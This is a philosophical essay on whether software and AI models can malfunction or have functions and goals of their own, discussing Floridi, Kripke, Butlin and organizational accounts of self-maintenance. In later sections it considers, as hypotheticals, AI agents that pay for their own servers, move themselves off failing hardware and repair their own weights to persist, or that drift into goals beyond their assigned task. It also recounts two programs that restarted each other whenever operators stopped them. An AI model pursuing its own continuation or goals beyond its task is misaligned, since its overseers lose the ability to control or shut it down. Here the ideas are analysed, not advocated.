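A starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car. Floridi and colleagues call this dysfunction, because the motor is less reliable than we can justifiably expect a motor of its type to be. They argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. All the copies contain the same instructions, so they work equally well on sound hardware, and if one does worse, the hardware is at fault. If they all do badly, the fault is in the design. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes *x* + *y*. Every copy will correctly add the numbers. A badly designed model of pen is similar, in that no single pen is defective compared with the others, but individual pens, unlike copies of a program, can also wear out.

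Floridi and colleagues allow that software can go wrong in a weaker sense, which they call misfunction. Something misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. A patch for the game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which was also the name of a file Windows needed to start up. As a result, several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the patch had this fault, so no copy misfunctioned compared with the others. In Floridi and colleagues' view, only a type of software can misfunction, and only in comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect.

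The argument works for design errors such as *x* + *y*, but less well for damaged copies. Suppose a brief electrical disturbance changes one instruction while a computer is copying a program, but leaves the computer and its disk sound. The new copy will fail on any machine. Floridi and colleagues are inclined to blame the hardware when a CD-ROM is scratched, but here the hardware is no longer faulty. They could reply that the altered copy belongs to a different type because its instructions differ. By that reasoning, a copy of *Middlemarch* with a misprint would not be a copy of *Middlemarch*. It seems better to say that a copy's type depends on what it was copied from, and that a copy can be a defective member of its type.

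A running process can also deteriorate. During the 1991 Gulf War, the software in American Patriot missile batteries used a slightly inaccurate value for a tenth of a second, so its timing error grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours, one battery's timing was off by a third of a second, and it failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. Restarting the system would have removed nearly all the error. Floridi and colleagues could rightly attribute the drift to a design error, since every copy would drift in the same way. But all tyres of a certain model also wear smooth in much the same way, and we still say a bald tyre no longer works properly.

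de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, make a broader objection. They say that the argument treats software as a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. In practice, software is too complex for anyone to find every fault in it, and running it depends on many other people's activities. A program that downloads exchange rates may stop working because a bank has changed the format of its data, for example, although no hardware has failed and the original design was reasonable. Their website, Understanding Software (2025), adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed or who could have foreseen it. Buda and colleagues reply that this only moves the blame to other engineers. In the EVE Online case, it would fall on those who designed Windows to allow the change.

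De Haas and Houkes seem right that software can malfunction without a design error or a hardware failure. This makes software more like other artifacts, but it doesn't give software its own norms. The damaged copy is defective compared with the original, and the Patriot's timing was wrong by the standard of the people who relied on it.

### Why a computer needs a norm

So far, we have assumed that there is a fact about what a machine is supposed to compute. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that nothing in the machine determines what that is. Suppose a machine adds small numbers correctly but gives wrong answers for some larger ones. Its answers also perfectly fit a different function, one that matches addition except where the machine's answers differ from it. Even if a wire melts, the results will be correct for some function. Kripke concluded that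 we can identify a malfunction only by reference to what the designer intended. If the designer had planned for the wire to melt, the machine would be working perfectly.

Real processors provide a similar case. Suppose a circuit adds binary numbers of up to 16 digits, and the connection that carries from the eighth digit to the ninth breaks. The circuit still gives 50 for 20 + 30, but it gives 44 for 200 + 100, because the lost carry was worth 256. Since the late 1990s, many processors have had instructions that block such carries on purpose, so that one wide adder can add several pairs of small numbers at once. Eight binary digits cannot represent anything above 255, and these instructions can start again from zero when a sum is too large. By that rule, 44 is the right answer. From the circuit's behaviour alone, we could not tell whether it was a broken 16-digit adder or a working pair of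 8-digit adders.

The same problem arises for the symbols a machine uses. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) discusses Michael Rescorla's example of a program for finding greatest common divisors. Given the numerals "115" and "20", it produces "5", which is correct in base 10. If the users read the numerals in base 13, the inputs are 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the same output is wrong.

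A theory of physical computation therefore needs a norm to allow for incorrect computation. Gualtiero Piccinini bases this norm on the machine's function. He defines a physical computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate digits or similar items according to a rule. On the goal-contribution theory he developed with Corey Maley, the 16-digit adder with the broken connection miscomputes because adders of that type regularly help people by adding large numbers.

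In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst argues that a programmer's error cannot make a computing mechanism miscompute if the mechanism is physically working correctly. On this view, the computer that runs the faulty sorting routine does not miscompute. In 2018, Dewhurst went further and tried to explain computation without functions of Piccinini's kind. On this later account, a machine's physical structure limits which computations we can attribute to it, and within those limits the attribution depends on what we want to explain, as Carl Craver holds about functions generally. The adder would then be broken only from the perspective of someone who wants to explain how it adds large numbers. This account avoids the question of what gives a thing its function, but it makes miscomputation depend partly on the investigator's interests.

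Chris Tucker replied to the general problem in *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018) by separating what a system computes from what it should compute. On his account, a system's present physical workings determine what it computes, its function determines what it should compute, and it miscomputes when it computes in a way that it shouldn't. The damaged circuit does add two pairs of small numbers, and this is a miscomputation because its function is to add large ones. Tucker's distinction seems right, because it lets us describe the circuit's behaviour without mentioning anyone's purposes, as Dewhurst wants, while keeping a norm by which that behaviour can be wrong. But we still need a theory of function to explain where the norm comes from, and for an adder it comes from people.

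On the organizational account, the standard for a living thing could come from the organism itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one. If a mutation reversed the comparison, the bacterium would still be computing some function perfectly, but it would swim away from its food. That would be a malfunction because it threatens the bacterium's existence, whatever anyone intended. This only partly answers Kripke, because many slightly different ways of comparing concentrations would keep the bacterium alive equally well, so its survival doesn't determine which of them is correct.

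### Software that checks itself

Programmers often build checks into their programs. The sorting routine could count the items in its result and report an error if the count was not *n*, which would catch the missing 2. But the check is only more program text. If the programmer repeated the mistake and compared the count with *n* − 1, the routine would pass its own test.

Some software also corrects the problems it finds. Companies often run several copies of an online service in case one crashes, and use a controller to replace any that do. Kubernetes, a widely used system that Google released in 2014, works on this principle. A simple controller might repeat these steps every few seconds:

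1. Read the required number of copies, *r*, from a file.
2. Count the copies that are running, *c*.
3. If *c* is less than *r*, start *r* − *c* copies.
4. If *c* is greater than *r*, stop *c* − *r* copies.

An operator has written 3 in the file. When one copy crashes, *c* falls to 2 and the controller starts another. Nobody has to intervene, and it is natural to say that the system has repaired itself.

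Now suppose the operator changes the 3 to 0. At the next check, *c* is 3 and *r* is 0, so the controller stops all three copies. It has followed the same four steps and closed the gap between *c* and *r* as successfully as before. Nothing in the loop shows whether the operator typed 0 by accident, which would be a disaster for the company, or deliberately, to save money on a service that nobody uses at night.

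The number in the file has the same role as the set point of the robot that learned to drain its battery. The controller doesn't need the copies to keep running, so no number is better or worse for it. Letting the software choose the number doesn't solve this. Many controllers add copies when traffic rises, but an operator still decides how much traffic each copy should handle.

Software can also keep its own processes running without relying on a number in a file. According to a story in the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' lore, programmers at Motorola in the 1970s planted two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, on a computer at Xerox to draw attention to a security flaw. Whenever an operator stopped one program, the other restarted it within milliseconds. Restarting the computer did not stop them, because they had added themselves to the list of software that ran at startup.

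This is closer to what organizational theories require, since each process helped keep the other in existence. However, the two did almost the same job, so there was little differentiation between them. They also needed to restart each other only when someone interfered, whereas a cell's parts decay even if nobody disturbs it. To restart its partner, each program only had to issue a command for the operating system to load a stored copy. The operating system, processor and disk did nearly all the work of producing the new process, and neither program could repair or replace them.

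## Where do the functions of a trained AI model come from?

The programmer who wrote the faulty sorting routine could say what each line was meant to do, but nobody can do this for the inside of a large language model, the kind of AI system that writes text, because nobody wrote it line by line. Engineers choose the general layout, a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out roughly random. A training program then runs the network on examples, scores its outputs, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error or raised the reward. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary network that learns in this way to match the credit scores human assessors have given. They point out that with different training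 data, the same starting network could have learned to pick out people's favourite movies.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). If the model gave the correct word a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, so the error is large when the model thought the correct word unlikely. Training often produces circuits, groups of units and connections that together do a recognizable job. One such circuit copies repeated text. Researchers have found circuits like it in real language models and call them induction heads, but the version here is simplified:

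1. One part of the circuit marks each word in the text with the word that came before it.
2. Another part takes the latest word, finds an earlier place marked with that word, and raises the probability of the word standing there.

Suppose a document mentions Marta Olszewska, and the word "Marta" appears again a page later. The circuit finds "Olszewska", which is marked as having followed "Marta", and raises its probability as the next word from 0.1 to 0.8. The prediction error on "Olszewska" falls from about 2.3 to 0.2. Documents often repeat names, so training retained the weights that do this. A company now uses the model in a customer-service assistant, where the circuit helps it repeat customers' names and order codes correctly. No engineer asked for the circuit, and we can suppose nobody at the company knows it exists.

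### What training retained the circuit for

One view applies the selected-effects account to learning, so a part's function is whatever effect led training to retain it. Butlin (2022) defends this view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, building on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Natural selection preserves traits because of their effects on survival and reproduction, and training preserves combinations of weights because of their effects on the score. On this view, the copying circuit has the function of copying because copying lowered the error. The circuit also warms the computer's chips, but that is not its function because training did not retain it for that effect.

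Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, because training adjusts a single network, not a population. Theories of this kind also face an old counterexample. Suppose a hose leaks gas that knocks out everyone who comes to mend it. The leak lasts because of its own effects, but knocking people out is not its function. The reply is that learning, unlike the leak, can build complex abilities that reliably produce certain outcomes. Learning also already has a function, because it either evolved or was designed.

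That last point helps with the leak, but it also shows that training-derived functions depend partly on people. Engineers set up the training to get a network that predicts text. They can't now change what training retained the circuit for, but the score came from them, not from the network's organization.

Suppose the company stores the weights less precisely to make the assistant cheaper to run. The circuit begins to match the wrong earlier words, and Marta Olszewska gets a reply addressed to someone else she mentioned. On the training-history view, the circuit is malfunctioning. Suppose instead that a customer types in a credit card number and the circuit helps copy it into a reply that other people will see. The company would call this a serious fault, but on the training-history view the circuit is not malfunctioning, because it is doing what training retained it for, just as a heart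 is not malfunctioning when it pumps blood out of a wound.

Philosophers who accept this view still disagree about what trained parts have the function of tracking. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that the lists of numbers that stand for words inside some networks describe the contexts in which words appear, so they concern text. They also direct the processes that use them, which makes them what Ruth Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The copying circuit's signal seems to fit this description, since it indicates which word followed last time and makes the network more likely to produce that word again.

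Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some internal states also have functions that concern the world outside the text. They distinguish a network's proximate function of predicting the next token from ultimate functions that its parts acquire during training. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states that matched the position on the board. When they altered these states to match a board with one disc switched to the other player, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. On this view, training retained the states because they tracked the board, so tracking the board is their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen with ordinary text only in limited domains. The copying circuit doesn't seem to need such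 a function, because the repetition of words is enough to explain why copying lowered the error.

Later training might give the circuit a further function. Companies usually adjust a language model using people's judgements of its answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who always prefer the more accurate of two answers. If the circuit survived this stage because it got order codes right, its function would now include giving the customer's actual code, even if it sometimes failed. But it might instead have survived because the method in their example includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, or because the judges' choices never affected it. To know the circuit's function on this view, we would have to know why it survived, which the finished weights do not show.

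### Functions of parts and goals of whole systems

The heart has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. Butlin thinks that training can give functions to the parts of any network, but that only some kinds of training give the whole system goals and so make it an agent.

The argument starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and the state causes pecking partly because of that correlation. For Dretske, this kind of learning makes the pecking an action. But AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, also meets his conditions. It learned to give the label "panda" when in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent, so Butlin concludes that Dretske left something out.

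AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each example and the network's answer has no effect on which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, the reward, and each output affects the situation the system faces next. The system therefore has to discover which outputs lead to rewards later on. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

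R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward just received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a customer-service assistant learns in this way, with γ equal to 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0. Asking for an order code earns nothing, but sending the correct refund afterwards earns 10 and ends the conversation. In the first conversation, the formula gives 0 for asking and 10 for the refund. The assistant adjusts each estimate by half of the result, so its estimate for the refund becomes 5. In the second conversation, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for asking, and the estimate for asking rises to 2.25. The assistant is learning to ask for the code because asking makes the rewarded refund possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that a system is an agent only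 if its learning is sensitive to such later effects.

This implies that a second network trained by supervised learning to copy every choice the assistant makes would not be an agent, even though it behaved the same way, because its training only involved comparing its answers with the correct ones. An assistant that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does.

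According to Butlin, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent either. When the model is used, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. This didn't happen in training, so the model couldn't learn to choose words for their effects on later ones. Models that also undergo reinforcement learning are harder to classify. If a whole reply counts as one output with one reward, the training resembles problems that Butlin excludes because the system's outputs don't change its situation, but if each word counts as an output, earlier words do affect later inputs. Companies now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors, which fit Butlin's account of agency more clearly.

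Butlin identifies a real difference between two ways of learning, and it explains why the assistant asks for the code. It is less clear that this difference determines what counts as an agent, since the copy would ask for the code just as persistently. Either way, having a goal in this sense doesn't give a system a standard of its own, because people decide what earns the reward, just as they choose a robot's set points.

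### Can a part have a function that nobody knows about?

An engineer who fits a fuel pump believes that it will deliver fuel. Nobody at the company has a corresponding belief about the copying circuit. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque neural networks therefore lack functions derived from intentions, according to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference. In outline, the argument is:

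1. A part gets a function from engineers' intentions only if they have suitable beliefs about how it works.
2. The engineers of an opaque network have no such beliefs about its parts.
3. So the parts do not get functions from the engineers' intentions.

Engineers can understand training even if step 2 is true. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in introductory courses often program the main training algorithm. But nobody can survey the trained network, because it has so many weights and they interact in complicated ways. Researchers do sometimes work out what a circuit does, though. If an engineer at the company found the copying circuit and decided to keep it, step 2 would no longer apply to that circuit, and it could have an intended function from then on. Nothing in the assistant would have changed, which is a reason to doubt step 1.

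The 2026 abstract rejects step 1. On its account, an AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A part then has a deployment function if it does something that contributes to the deployment function of the whole, even if the people involved don't know about the part. For example, ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the abstract argues that forming them was a function of the minerals because the Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea.

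Likewise, the copying circuit has the deployment function of repeating names and codes, because this helps the assistant serve customers. It would have this function even if the same weights had come about by accident. Suppose another company used the same model to reword documents, and copying only interfered. The circuit would then have no deployment function there, but its training-derived function would not change.

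The example of concrete is convincing, and it limits what we can infer from a designer's ignorance. The unexplained genes in the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 could have derived functions, like the minerals in concrete, even though the bacterium's makers did not know what those genes did. The better reason to think the genes have functions of their own is that they help keep the cell alive.

Malfunctions are harder to identify on this view. When the less precise weights make the circuit copy the wrong name, it stops making its usual contribution, so it malfunctions. Whether it malfunctions in the credit card case depends on how we describe that contribution. If the circuit's function is to copy whatever came next last time, it has worked properly and the assistant has failed for some other reason. If its function is to copy the details that a good reply needs, it has malfunctioned. Both descriptions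 fit the replies that satisfied customers, so we can't tell which is correct from the circuit's contribution to those replies.

Letting users give a system functions also makes functions too easy to acquire. If a fraudster used the assistant to extract card numbers, the circuit would then have the function of helping with fraud. Artiga's requirement that the person have some control over the object might not exclude this case, because the fraudster controls the conversation. It is more plausible that the assistant is functioning as a tool for fraud without having that function.

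The abstract's main argument against training-derived functions is that they don't explain what researchers want to explain. People who study the insides of AI models usually want to predict and fix failures, so they care about what a part does for the model's present task. To learn this, they have to break the network into components and see what each contributes, as *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) also argues. They can do that without knowing how training went. This is a good point about repairs, but history is often useful for predicting failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research showing that the statistics of the training text strongly affect how language models behave. An engineer who knew only that the circuit helped with order codes might not worry about card numbers, but would have reason to after learning that training had retained it for copying anything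 repeated.

We can accept both as real functions of the circuit, because the training-derived function helps explain why the circuit exists, while the deployment function describes what the company needs from it.

### Why a history of training is not self-maintenance

On the organizational account, the copying circuit has a function if it now helps to maintain a system that maintains it. Something similar seems to have happened during training, when the training program kept the circuit because it lowered the error. This fits Larry Wright's formula that a thing is there because of what it does.

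But training ended before the company installed the assistant, which now reads its weights from storage without changing them. If customers never repeated another word, the circuit would go unused but last as long as the rest of the network, whereas an unused muscle wastes away. The circuit exists because of its effects during training, and nothing it does now helps maintain it. The organizational account therefore treats training as history, and an account based on history can give the circuit a function that the organizational account doesn't.

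Even during training, the circuit did not meet the condition of contributing to the system's maintenance. It helped lower the error, but a network with high error is no less likely to persist than one with low error. Butlin mentions in a note that Shea also allows functions based on contributions to an organism's persistence, separate from learning. So one can accept that training produces functions and still regard self-maintenance as a different source of them.

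Now suppose the company keeps training the assistant on each day's conversations. If copying stopped lowering the error, later changes would probably overwrite the circuit, so its survival would depend on what it does now. A common technique called weight decay would make this dependence stronger. At each step, the training program replaces a weight *w* with

(1 − ηλ)*w* − η*g*

where *g* is how fast the error rises as *w* increases, and η and λ are small positive numbers. If η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, every step shrinks the weight by 0.01 percent, apart from any change due to the examples. A weight that made no difference to the error would fall to half its size in about 6,900 steps.

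The circuit would then decay unless it stayed useful, which resembles precariousness. Circuits could also come to depend on each other. Suppose another circuit turns a copied order code into the right delivery date, and copying codes lowers the error only because this second circuit uses the copies. If either circuit failed, the other would no longer lower the error and would gradually decay. This is probably as close as the parts of a network could come to organizational closure under this kind of training.

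However, only the training program renews the circuits, like the pumps that keep Bickhard's vat supplied with chemicals. The circuits affect the error the program measures, but they don't maintain the program, which would run just as well if both of them failed. The program also causes the decay. If the company stopped training the assistant, the weights would stop shrinking and the circuits would last indefinitely in storage, whereas a cell breaks down when its maintenance stops.

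The standard would also still come from outside. If the engineers changed the score to count repeated words as errors, the same training program would remove the copying circuit as efficiently as it had preserved it. The assistant would become less useful to customers, but the network would still exist.

If the network and the training program were treated as a single system, the renewal would happen inside that system. But the circuits would still do nothing to keep the program running or maintain the computers it runs on. That could change only if the training depended on what the model did, for example if the model ran the training program itself.

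## Do language models and AI agents maintain themselves?

Training usually ends before anyone uses a language model, so we have to judge whether the finished model maintains itself by what it does now, not by what the training program did to keep useful circuits going. The answer could depend on what we count as the system, because the same model can exist as a file of weights on a disk, a process answering a question, or part of an agent that keeps notes and carries out tasks.

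### Weights in storage and in use

A model with 100 billion two-byte weights is a 200-gigabyte file. A solid-state drive stores the file as electric charge trapped in memory cells, and the charge slowly leaks. The industry standard requires a data-centre drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for only three months without power at 40°C. The file would therefore decay without upkeep, but it does none of the upkeep itself. The drive's controller rewrites fading data, other software keeps spare copies, and technicians replace broken drives. The file did not produce its weights either, so it meets none of the three conditions.

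*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) contrasts organisms, which have to spend energy to persist, with algorithms, which people can store, erase and reload without affecting how well they work. A frozen embryo also persists without spending energy, but it has to maintain itself once it thaws, so it is fairer to compare organisms with a model in use than with a stored one.

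To answer a question, a server loads the weights into working memory, and the model calculates a probability for each possible next word. The server picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The memory chips have to keep refreshing the stored charge, and the model plays no part in this. Answering doesn't change the weights, and the server normally discards the intermediate results after the conversation.

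When a language model writes a reply, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. The server then runs the model again whatever the word was, unless the model has produced a marker that ends the reply or reached a length limit. So although the process appears to keep itself going, the words don't prevent it from breaking down. A model that never produced the end marker would keep the process going for longer, and its users would rightly call this a fault.

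It is also unclear what would be maintaining itself. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, consider the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware underneath. The hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, even when it is processing nothing. None of the three produces the others the way a cell's enzymes and membrane produce each other.

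### Agents that keep notes and pay rent

In the software industry, an AI agent is a model connected to a program that carries out the model's commands, such as to search the web or run code, and returns the results. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such systems to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to do its bookkeeping. The agent keeps a file of notes about suppliers and has written a script that downloads bank statements. When the bank changes its website, the script stops working and the agent repairs it. So the agent produces and maintains some of its own parts, and these parts do different jobs. Storage hardware keeps the notes and the script from physically decaying, but they still go out of date, and the agent updates them itself.

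However, the script maintains the firm's accounts, not the agent. Without it, the agent would do worse work, but the same model would still start up the next morning. The firm might eventually cancel a useless agent, but this is just the same usefulness loop that keeps a lift in service. Notes about how to log in or restart after a crash have a better claim to an intrinsic function, because they help to keep the agent running. They form a small loop, like the brackets that a RepRap printer makes for itself. But the model that reads the notes carries out nearly all of the agent's activity, and the agent neither made the model nor renews it.

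An agent that obtained its own computing power would have a stronger claim to maintaining itself. Suppose it rents a server by the month and sells translations to pay for it. If it stopped earning, the provider would delete its files, so its existence would depend on its activity. But the provider's staff would still replace the drives, and factories would still make the chips. A person also buys food, but her body turns the food into tissue, while the agent would be paying others to maintain its hardware. It would contribute to its upkeep without producing its most important parts. Its claim would be weaker if its developer kept a backup or would pay the rent anyway, because it would then survive whatever it did. The claim would be stronger if the agent repaired its own weights and moved itself off failing servers. If it also ran the machines that made its hardware, and replaced parts as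 fast as they wore out, the larger system of agent and machines could meet all three conditions.

### Three tests for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar verdict on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, by asking whether it is an agent. They use a definition that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009, which sets three requirements:

1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
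2. Normativity: this process gives the system standards by which its activity can go well or badly.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its behaviour, which it regulates by those standards.

The last requirement excludes things that merely happen to benefit a system. A nurse's care may be good by the patient's standard, but the patient has not acted.

ChatGPT fails the test of individuality because people and their tools keep it in existence, and what it does has no direct effect on it. It fails the test of normativity because doing badly does not put it at risk of breaking down, and engineers chose the measure of error that sets its targets. Barandiaran and Almendros say it only partly fails the test of asymmetry. It waits for a prompt and then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its output. But the output becomes new input, and memory and planning tools give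 the system more influence over what it does next.

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without help, but it doesn't define its own identity or norms. They don't conclude that language models are trivial, though. ChatGPT is an unusual automaton because it can hold a conversation and gives people access to a huge body of human writing, like a library that talks. Its replies have the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from texts by people who had purposes, and further training keeps the replies within limits that people accept. A reply can therefore follow a plan that isn't the model's own purpose.

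Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence concerned the models of the time, although they updated their paper in 2025. They wrote that a language model never realizes its mistake unless somebody prompts it, but models that work through a problem before answering now often correct themselves partway through. They also warned that an agent's errors pile up when no person catches them. If each step of a task succeeds 98 percent of the time, a task of 50 steps succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 95 percent of the time, so this was never a permanent limit. By 2026, agents could work on programming tasks for hours. Some agents also start work on a schedule, without a new prompt.

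These changes weaken the case based on asymmetry, but they hardly affect the other two tests. Correcting a mistake does not make a model's existence depend on getting things right. If a model kept learning while people used it, its activity would affect it directly, which would remove one of the reasons given under individuality. But this learning would be maintenance only if it helped keep the system in existence.

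Rafiee and Sutton distinguish evaluating one's own behaviour from having one's own criteria for evaluating it, and they compare several kinds of AI on the first. A system that learns from labelled examples does not evaluate its own behaviour. A planning program checks whether it has met a fixed condition, and a control system, such as a thermostat, measures how far it currently is from a target. A reinforcement learning system goes further and evaluates its behaviour by what it leads to over time. Rafiee and Sutton count this as part of what normativity requires, although the criteria still come from outside the system.

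Rafiee and Sutton place language models among the systems that do not evaluate themselves, arguing that these models learn to imitate human text. That describes the first stage of training but not the whole process, since companies now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. By Rafiee and Sutton's own reasoning, a model trained this way has had the part of normativity that they grant to reinforcement learning.

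### Why only organisms would set goals

Jaeger thinks no algorithm has goals of its own. A programmer, or someone else, provides its instructions, data and target. In machine learning the target can be very general, such as completing any text in a language, but it still comes from outside, unlike a bacterium's goal of staying alive.

This argument is weak if it relies only on where the target came from, because people chose the genes of the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 and its parts still have functions for the cell. Jaeger's point about self-manufacture is stronger. A cell's DNA specifies enzymes that help to read and copy the DNA, so what we might call the cell's software helps to build the hardware that runs it. Engineers deliberately keep software and hardware separate in computers so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger says that to overcome this difference, an algorithm would have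 to generate its own hardware according to its own goals.

This premise applies to any program on an ordinary computer, not just to the models of 2023. A newer model may help engineers design a chip, but factories still make the chip. However, the premise concerns only the program, considered apart from its machine. A robot that made its own motors and switching circuits could run an ordinary program, and the whole robot would then be the system that maintains itself, even though its software was separate from its hardware.

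In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that goals require self-maintenance.

1. A system has a goal only if it wants something, and it wants something only if it has needs.
2. It has needs only if it is organizationally closed and must keep rebuilding the constraints on which its existence depends.
3. To choose between goals, it must also regulate its dealings with its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it.
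4. Algorithms are not organizationally closed.
5. So algorithms have no goals.

Roli and colleagues do not mean conscious wanting, since they think bacteria qualify. Step 4 is true of the systems people use in 2026, as it was in 2022. The weakest point is the link between goals and needs. A particular goal need not serve survival, as the smoker's wish for a cigarette shows. Roli and colleagues could reply that only a being with needs can want anything at all, but they would have to establish that. On Butlin's account of learning, a system can have goals without having any needs. The designers' choice of rewards shows that the system lacks a standard of its own, but it does not show that the system has no goals in this weaker sense.

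### The separate argument about computation

Roli and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence. This argument concerns what computers can work out, not how they stay in existence. It relies on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer an agent. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another. According to Roli and colleagues, an algorithm can only combine categories and rules that were already in its programming or data, at least implicitly. It therefore can't discover a truly new use, however powerful the computer, and putting it in a robot doesn't help. Jaeger similarly says that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is well defined, while organisms have to work out what the problem is.

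Even if this argument succeeded, it would not settle whether a machine could have intrinsic functions. The three conditions don't require a system to discover anything, so a robot could meet them by remaking its own parts in a fixed routine. And a program would not maintain itself by finding new uses for an engine block. The closure of living things doesn't obviously put them beyond computation, either. Roli and colleagues mention that other researchers have written a computer model of the biologist Robert Rosen's diagram of closure. Roli and colleagues take Rosen to have shown only that no single model captures everything an organism could do.

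Roli and colleagues connect the two arguments by saying that an algorithm cannot tell which properties of an object are relevant because nothing matters to it. But someone else's goal seems to be enough to determine what is relevant. A person who has to open a coconut for a guest will look for a hard edge, even if she dislikes coconut.

The argument about computation looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2022, because a chatbot can easily suggest cracking a coconut on an engine block. Roli and colleagues anticipated cases like this and replied that whatever a trained network finds was already implicit in its training. That reply is hard to test, because we could describe almost any discovery that way afterwards.

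The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark offers a clearer test. Its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim. Barandiaran and Almendros cited it in 2025 as a test that was easy for people without special expertise and hard for language models. Jaeger could say that each game is still a small world, whose designers decided what counts as winning. A high score would therefore be evidence that programs can work out what is relevant in a new situation, but not that they set their own goals.

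Progress on such tests also doesn't show whether a system maintains itself. *A Matter of Time* proposes measuring skill and closure separately, and predicts that an ordinary machine may score high on skill and low on closure. A cell may score high on closure but lower on creating new possibilities for action.

### Agency without self-maintenance

Other philosophers define agency without requiring a system to maintain itself. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent be able to do certain things without outside control, so he can call language models agents that lack intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think this definition is too broad, because a theory of agency has to explain why reaching for a bicycle is an action but being blown towards it by the wind is not.

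*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives a more demanding account of agency. It starts from people and higher animals but deliberately doesn't require life or consciousness. On this account, three things always influence what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves. The agent's actions also change all three. An agent starts with goals that a designer or nature gave it and develops new ones through its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to open food with a stone may start trying to crack other things.

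In 2024, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents in this sense, but that two existing systems had most of what was needed. One was a simulated town by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose residents remember what they do, draw conclusions about themselves and change their plans. When one resident organized a Valentine's party, some of the others accepted invitations and rearranged their day. The other, Coscientist, could plan and run real chemistry experiments, but it had only four fixed tools and kept no memories between experiments. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested giving one system both a lasting memory like the residents' and real tools that it could adapt.

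Agents in 2026 can often keep notes between sessions and write new tools for themselves, so the obstacles that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil identified in Coscientist do not apply to all software. It is less clear whether these agents develop new goals or only new steps towards the goals that users give them. If the bookkeeping agent repairs its script, it is still doing the firm's accounts. If its experience led it to start reorganizing the firm's other files, and to continue after this stopped helping with the accounts, it would be more like the monkey.

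The two approaches can classify the same system differently. Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium as a standard example of an agent, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that single-celled organisms qualify, because their reactions seem to depend on their kind rather than on what each has learned. A software agent with a long memory and its own goals could qualify on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account yet fail the test of individuality. One need not choose between the approaches for every purpose, but on the organizational account, only self-maintenance bears on whether a system's parts have intrinsic functions. If an agent did develop its own goals, a script it wrote to pursue them would have a derived function, as a corkscrew does, but the function would come from the software's purposes rather than a person's.

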